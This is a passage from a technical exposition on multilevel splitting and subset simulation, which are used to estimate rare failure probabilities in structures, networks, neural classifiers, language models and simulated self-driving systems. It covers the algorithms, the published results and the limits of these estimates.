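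Structural engineers used the idea more than a decade before the dodecahedron work. *Estimation of small failure probabilities in high dimensions by subset simulation* (Au and Beck, 2001) introduced a method for estimating the probability that a structure's response to a random load, such as an earthquake, exceeds a safe limit. A computer model of the shaking may take more than a thousand random numbers as input. Subset simulation typically keeps the 10% of inputs with the strongest response and starts a Markov chain from each. The chain proposes a small change to each number separately and rejects the resulting input if the response falls below the current threshold. It changes the numbers separately because a standard chain, which accepts or rejects a thousand changes together, would hardly ever move.

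*Sequential Monte Carlo samplers* (Del Moral, Doucet and Jasra, 2006) presents a general theory of moving a population of samples through a series of probability distributions by weighting, copying and Markov chain moves. Splitting with such moves is the case in which each distribution is the original one restricted to scores above a higher threshold. Del Moral later worked with Cérou, Furon and Guyader to apply this approach to rare events with fixed inputs, including a version that chooses its thresholds as it runs.

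Botev and Kroese (2012) introduced generalized splitting. Subset simulation sets its thresholds from the same samples it uses for the estimate, which causes a small bias that shrinks as the number of samples grows. Botev and Kroese instead fix the thresholds in a separate pilot run, so their estimate is unbiased for any number of samples.

### When the moves mix slowly

A chain *mixes* quickly if its state soon becomes nearly independent of where it started. If the chain does not move at all, each list that passes the first level is copied repeatedly, and either all its copies reach the last level or none do. The estimate is still unbiased, but despite the extra computation it is no more precise than one from crude simulation with two networks per run.

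Most chains fall between this and perfect mixing. Au and Beck account for the correlation between samples by multiplying the variance of each stage by a correction factor. If the factor is 4, for example, a thousand samples give as much information as 250 independent ones. Making more moves before accepting a copy lowers the factor but takes longer.

A chain may also move freely within one region and almost never reach another. In the dodecahedron, a list that cuts off one chosen node can switch to cutting off the other only if all three links at the second node get late repair times while the first is still cut off. The chance of this in one pass over the links is about 1 in 180 at level 0.25, 1 in 30,000 at level 0.5 and 1 in a billion at level 1. From about the halfway point, each list in practice stays at one end of the network. This matters little in the dodecahedron, because the two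 ends are equally likely and a reasonably large population contains plenty of lists for each.

It can cause large errors in a less symmetrical network. Suppose one weak cut set fails with probability 10⁻⁹, and a thousand stronger ones fail with probability 10⁻¹³ each. The weak one causes ten out of eleven disconnections. At level 0.5, however, only one list in eleven depends on it. If the chain can't switch between cut sets from then on and a run has twenty independent lists at that level, there is a 15% chance that none of them involves the weak cut set. Such a run will give an estimate about 11 times too low, and the lists that reach the last level will show no sign of the error.

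This is the same failure as in the two queues, except that a cut set is missing instead of customers in queue 1. Once the regions are effectively separate, more moves per copy will not fix it. A larger population at the early levels helps, as do many independent runs. Moves that can jump between regions also help, if the user knows enough about the problem to design them.

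## Estimating how often a neural network fails

Splitting with Markov chain moves works for any model that turns random inputs into a score, including a trained neural network. A network that reads handwritten digits, for example, takes the brightness of each pixel in an image, passes these numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, and produces one number for each digit from 0 to 9. Its answer is the digit with the highest number. The constants in the arithmetic are set during training and stay fixed afterward, so the same image always gets the same answer and any randomness has to come from the inputs.

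The user supplies a trained network, a probability distribution for its inputs, and a requirement for its output. The aim is to estimate the probability that a random input makes the network break the requirement. For example, if a network correctly classifies an image of a 7, how often will it classify the image as a different digit when every pixel changes at random by up to a tenth of the brightness scale?

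Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted multilevel splitting to this problem. They presented the work in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and cited Kahn and Harris's 1951 paper on shielding as a source of the method. Most parts of the shielding calculation have a counterpart:

| Radiation shield | Neural network |
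|---|---|
| Particle | Input |
| Surface inside the shield | Score level |
| Weight of a particle | Product of the surviving fractions so far |
| Russian roulette | Discarding the lowest-scoring inputs |
| Collisions after a split | Markov chain moves after copying |

The analogy with neutron transport is weakest for Russian roulette. A neutron that has turned back may still get through the shield, but an input's score doesn't change, and an input that scores below the current level cannot be a failure. The program can therefore discard every input below that level without biasing the estimate.

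### The algorithm

The score is the highest number the network gives to any wrong answer, minus the number it gives to the right one. The "right" answer is the network's answer for the unaltered image. For example, if the right answer is the digit 7, and the network gives 9.1 to 7 and its next-highest number, 4.0, to the digit 1, the score is 4.0 − 9.1 = −5.1. A score of zero or more counts as a failure.

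Webb and colleagues usually kept the top 10% of inputs in each round. With that setting, the program works like this:

1. Draw N inputs at random from the chosen distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the level at the lowest score among the top 10%, or at zero if that score is above zero.
3. Multiply the running estimate, which starts at 1, by the fraction of inputs that score at or above the level.
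4. If the running estimate has fallen below a chosen minimum, stop and report zero.
5. If the level is zero, stop and report the running estimate. The surviving inputs are examples of failures.
6. Otherwise, discard the inputs below the level and draw N copies at random from the survivors.
7. Move each copy M times, as described below, compute the new scores and return to step 2.

At each step, the program proposes a small random change to the input. It rejects the change if the score would fall below the level or a pixel would leave its permitted range. If all permitted inputs are equally likely, it accepts all remaining proposals. Otherwise, it accepts a move to a less likely input only some of the time, such as one time in three when the new input is a third as likely. This Metropolis-Hastings rule preserves the original distribution restricted to scores above the level.

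The program usually rejects large changes, and very small ones leave the copies almost identical, so it adjusts the size of the changes after each round, aiming to accept about 23% of them. It also moves every input, whereas an earlier version of the algorithm moved only the replacements for discarded inputs. Moving them all reduces the correlation that builds up from one round to the next.

Step 4 handles the case where a network has no failures in the permitted range, which does not arise with shields. Without this step, the level would creep toward the highest score any input can reach and never get to zero. The running estimate can only fall, so once it drops below the minimum, the final estimate would be below it too. In one experiment the minimum was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁹. If each round multiplies the estimate by a tenth, a run falls below that minimum after 109 rounds.

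### A failure rate of three in a billion

Suppose the program uses 1,000 inputs and keeps the top 100 for eight rounds. After the eighth round of copying and moving, 300 of the 1,000 inputs score zero or more. The estimate is

0.1⁸ × 0.3 = 3 × 10⁻⁹.

If each copy makes 20 moves per round, the program evaluates the network 1,000 times at the start and 20,000 times in each of eight rounds, or 161,000 times in all.

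The error formula for independent samples gives a squared relative error of 0.009 for each of the eight fractions of 0.1 and 0.0023 for the final fraction of 0.3. These nine values add up to 0.074, so the relative error of the estimate is about 27%. Crude simulation would need about 4.5 billion evaluations to reach the same error.

But 20 moves may not be enough to make the copies independent. If correlation multiplied the variance of every stage after the first by four, the relative error would be 52%. Crude simulation would need 1.2 billion evaluations to match that, still far more than splitting. Webb and colleagues were more cautious, using between 100 and 2,000 moves per round. The table compares the example with their usual settings for a small network, assuming independence in both cases.

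| Inputs | Moves per round | Network evaluations | Relative error | Crude evaluations for the same error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 161,000 | 27% | 4.5 billion |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 80 million | 9% | 45 billion |

The moves account for nearly all the computation. With a thousand moves per round, splitting is about 560 times as efficient as crude simulation, compared with 28,000 times in the first row.

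### The first tests

In 2018, the main alternative was *formal verification*, which tries to prove that no input in a given range breaks a requirement. Such proofs were feasible only for small networks, so Webb and colleagues began with one. It had six inputs and a few dozen internal units, and it predicted whether two cars on given paths would collide. Researchers had written 500 requirements for it, and formal verification had already shown that the network could break 172 of them and could never break the other 328.

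Splitting reported zero for all 328 unbreakable requirements and found at least one failure for each of the other 172. Crude simulation with ten billion inputs per requirement found no failures for eight of the 172 because they were too rare. It took about three minutes per requirement, while a typical splitting run took about three seconds. Where crude simulation found enough failures for a reliable estimate, the two methods agreed closely.

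In these tests, keeping 25% or 50% of the inputs in each round biased the estimates for the rarer failures, although keeping a larger share lowers the variance in theory. The number of moves also mattered much more at these settings than at 10%. This is probably because a one-in-a-million failure takes about 20 rounds at 50% but only six at 10%, and each round adds a little error if the copies have not fully separated.

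Image networks were a harder test because each pixel is an input. A handwritten digit from the MNIST collection has 784 pixels, and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values. For digits, 250 moves per round gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy, while photographs needed more moves. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes. A crude simulation of five billion inputs took about 20 minutes and was useful only when failures were fairly common.

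The largest network had about two million parameters, so memory limited the program to 300 inputs at a time. The results agreed with crude simulation where a comparison was possible. With only 300 inputs, though, the ideal formula gives a relative error of 42% for a failure probability of one in a million, so a single run would give little more than the order of magnitude.

Webb and colleagues also estimated how a digit-reading network's failure probability on 50 images changed during training meant to make it resist pixel changes of up to 0.1. The network already resisted most changes of 0.1 at the start, and it became more robust to changes of 0.2. For changes of 0.3, it began to get worse after about 20 passes through the training data. This would have been hard to see with a yes-or-no test, because a network can become much more or less likely to fail on an image without the test's answer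 changing.

The training method could also certify some images as safe, meaning that no permitted change would alter the network's answer. The share of certified images is a lower bound on the share that are really safe. The share for which splitting finds no failure is an upper bound, because any image with a failure is unsafe, but splitting can miss failures. Unlike splitting, certification ran out of memory for changes of 0.2 and 0.3, and for changes of 0.1 early in training.

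### Networks that drive

Unlike a network that reads a digit, which gives one answer, a network that controls a car makes a new decision many times a second while other vehicles move around it. In a simulator that keeps generating random traffic and weather, each run is a random trajectory through time, like the path of a particle. The program can save a dangerous moment, copy it and continue each copy with different traffic, as Kahn and Harris did with particles. Because the new random events make the copies differ, no Markov chain moves are needed.

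Splitting requires a simulator that can restart from a saved state. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines the failure probability over whole sequences of disturbances, and notes that some testing algorithms need to simulate a single time step from a given state, which not every simulator allows. Splitting would also require saving the controller's memory, such as its running estimate of where the other cars are.

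*Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) applies the older procedure to a simulated communication network with no learned controller. The network fails when a delay stays at or above a limit for a set number of consecutive time steps. With the same amount of computation, splitting did better than crude simulation when the failure probability was one in a thousand or less.

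*Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) tests OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system that uses neural networks to interpret camera images. The paper treats each scenario as one fixed input, consisting of the weather, the starting positions and speeds of six vehicles, and the behaviour of the five that OpenPilot does not control. The program changes these settings with Markov chain moves. Although the simulations unfold over time, it runs each new scenario from the beginning instead of copying a simulation midway.

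With this choice, the testing program only has to send in a scenario and receive one number. It needs no access to the inner workings of the software, so the manufacturer can keep them secret. But every move requires a complete simulation.

Norden and colleagues scored each simulation, which ran for up to ten seconds, by its shortest *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. They counted any score below 0.1 seconds as a failure, which happened in about one simulation in 10,000. Since a car covers about 200 metres in a simulation, that is one failure per 1,250 miles. They checked the splitting estimates against 160,000 crude simulations, which would contain only about 16 failures, so the reference value itself has a relative error of about 25%.

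For events with a probability below one in a thousand, splitting had a lower variance than crude simulation with the same number of runs. The improvement reached a factor of ten for the rarest events tested. For more common events, crude simulation was better. The paper's headline claim of needing a hundred times fewer simulations refers to a second stage, which used the failures found by splitting to train a model for importance sampling.

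The failures fell into four groups, which differed in weather and in how fast the vehicles were moving relative to each other. Failures in rain were about twice as likely as failures in direct sunlight. In one crash, the sun blinded the vision system, which correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead, but the planning software did not allow for that uncertainty and the simulated car accelerated into the one ahead. Testing either part alone would not have revealed the problem. The crash rate may not carry over to real roads, because the simulated car had no radar and the tests left out the system that checks whether the driver is paying attention.

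In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of ways to test self-driving systems, industry practitioners said they already used techniques similar to subset simulation. They saw the large number of variables in a realistic scenario as a key limitation.

### Learning the score

The score for a misclassified image can be computed directly from the network's output, but other failures may have no obvious measure of how close an input is to failing. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) learn such a measure from examples. They train a second network, an encoder, to map each input to a point in space so that failures and normal inputs land in different regions. The score measures how close a point is to the failures, for instance by its distance from their centre. Subset simulation then uses this score as usual.

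They tested the method on 100 handwritten digits with random changes, using a million crude simulations per digit as the reference.

| Method | Average failure probability | Average error per digit |
|---|---|---|
| Crude simulation (reference) | 0.00403 | – |
| Best learned score | 0.00403 | 0.00001 |
| Conventional subset simulation | 0.00964 | 0.00572 |

The learned score reduced the average error by a factor of about 500, but two facts make this less impressive. Failures with a probability of 0.4% are common enough that crude simulation can estimate the probability to within 10% using about 25,000 inputs. The conventional version also did unusually badly. Wang and colleagues attribute its overestimates to badly set thresholds, which they took from an earlier tool. Estimates made with Webb and colleagues' simple score, which needs no encoder, agreed well with crude simulation on the same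 kind of image.

A learned score also needs examples of failures before the estimation begins, much as Booth's weight window generator needed particles that had already scored. If failures are so rare that nobody has seen one, there is nothing to train the encoder on. If the known failures are all of one kind, the score may lead the program away from other kinds.

Language models raise a further difficulty because text is made of separate words and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Parulekar and Liu therefore apply the Markov chain moves to the 512 numbers that a small language model computes just before choosing its next word or piece of a word. The rare event is that the model chooses one particular word. The exact distribution of these numbers is unknown, so Parulekar and Liu fit an approximate one to a sample.

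Parulekar and Liu compared the estimates with crude simulations of about four billion inputs. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, the earlier method won because it tended to overestimate. Some of the splitting estimates were far too low, which Parulekar and Liu traced to errors in how often the fitted distribution produced extreme values. The moves can also produce numbers that no actual text would give. The experiments don't show whether the method would work on a model of modern size.

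### Calculating bounds on the probability

Another approach is to compute upper and lower bounds on the failure probability. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) does this for networks built from *ReLU* units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the sign of every unit's input is known, the network reduces to a linear formula, and the probability is comparatively easy to calculate.

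The program starts with rough linear bounds on the network's output. Suppose these put the probability of correct behaviour between 0.90 and 0.99, and the user wants to know whether it is at least 0.95. The program picks a unit whose input could have either sign and bounds the two cases separately. The negative case might contribute between 0.38 and 0.39 to the probability of correct behaviour, and the other case between 0.58 and 0.59. The total is then between 0.96 and 0.98, so the probability is above 0.95. If the bounds were still too wide to decide, the program would divide the case with the widest gap between its bounds. The paper calls this step splitting, but it is unrelated to multilevel splitting, which copies simulated histories.

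Wang and Tsiotras prove that the procedure always finishes with the right answer if it can calculate the probability of each case exactly. The table shows how often the better of its two versions for each network finished within two minutes. They compared the procedure with a single set of bounds for the whole problem and with an earlier method that divides the range of inputs.

| Network | Single set of bounds | Dividing the inputs | BaB-prob |
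|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 256 units | 70% | 33% | 100% |
| Digits, 10 layers of 1,024 units | 7% | 7% | 57% |
| Digits, 2 convolutional layers of 64 channels | 37% | 0% | 57% |
| Photographs, 4 convolutional layers of 32 channels | 3% | 0% | 33% |

A convolutional layer applies the same small calculation to every part of an image. For networks with only four or five inputs, dividing the inputs worked better.

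All these tests checked whether the network behaves correctly at least 95% of the time, which allows it to fail once in 20 tries. Showing that a network fails less than once in a billion tries would be much harder, because the bounds would have to be within about 10⁻⁹ of each other. The implementation also estimates the probability of each case by random sampling, since an exact calculation can take too long. In nearly all the tests, this left less than a one-in-10,000 chance of a wrong verdict, which is good enough for a 95% threshold. But ordinary sampling would need billions of samples to resolve a difference of 10⁻⁹. For now, BaB-prob can settle whether failures are uncommon, and splitting can be used to estimate how rare they are.

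### What the estimate does not guarantee

An estimate of zero from splitting does not prove that a network is safe, although any failure that splitting finds is real. Webb and colleagues reply that proof of safety is often out of reach, and that most applications can tolerate a small risk. A manufacturer then needs to know whether the failure probability is below the tolerable level. A network that fails on one input in a trillion may be acceptable, even though a verifier would reject it.

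The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that the estimate is accurate. *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates* (Bousquet, 2024) argues that certifying a critical system requires an upper bound that very likely exceeds the true probability, preferably by no more than a factor of ten. Crude simulation can supply one. If ten billion random inputs produce no failures, the failure probability is below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ with 95% confidence. Splitting offers no such simple bound, because its inputs depend on one another and the Markov chain may not have explored the whole space.

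Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for their version, but it limits overestimates, and this purpose requires a limit on underestimates. If the estimate of each stage is not too high on average, then with 95% confidence the running estimate never exceeds 20 times the true probability. An estimate of 10⁻⁶ would therefore imply a true value of at least 5 × 10⁻⁸, but it would not rule out a true value of 10⁻³. The two-queue estimate that was 40 times too low would have satisfied this guarantee.

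The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. Random changes to pixels are a poor model of fog or a dirty lens, and an even poorer model of an attacker. Suppose a network's score depends equally on all 784 pixels of a digit, and the network fails when the total change in brightness reaches half the maximum allowed. An attacker can cause a failure by brightening every pixel by half the permitted amount. Independent random changes mostly cancel out, and the probability that they reach that total is less than 10⁻¹³⁹. With a minimum of e⁻²⁵⁰, the program would report this probability as zero.

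Webb and colleagues accept this point and say that against an effective attacker, the distance to the nearest failure may matter more than how common failures are. For accidental failures, the remedy is a better distribution. Norden and colleagues used a model of driver behaviour based on recordings of real highway traffic, but they warn that no search method can correct for an unrealistic simulator. They add that the dangerous scenarios a search finds are useful even if their estimated probabilities are wrong. BaB-prob has the same limitation, since its bounds also depend on an assumed distribution.

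The most serious problem, as with the two queues, arises when the program misses a group of failures early on. Norden and colleagues note that the number of samples and how well the Markov chain mixes limit the kinds of failure that splitting finds.

Some failures may have no early stages. For example, a network might misread any image in which ten particular pixels are all bright, but behave normally if even one of them is dark. The score doesn't distinguish images with nine of these pixels bright from images with none, so the program doesn't favor the ones closer to failure when it makes copies. A shield whose first layer stops nearly every particle poses the same difficulty.

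Larger populations and independent runs help here too, but they require more computation, and Bousquet points out that Markov chains can already increase the number of model evaluations dramatically. Comparing splitting with crude simulation on more common failures, as Webb and colleagues did, can expose a bias in the moves but cannot show that the program has found every kind of rare failure. Attacks provide a different check because they search for failures without regard to probability. If an attack finds a kind of failure that never appears among the program's surviving inputs, the user should find out whether it is too improbable to matter or whether the program missed it.
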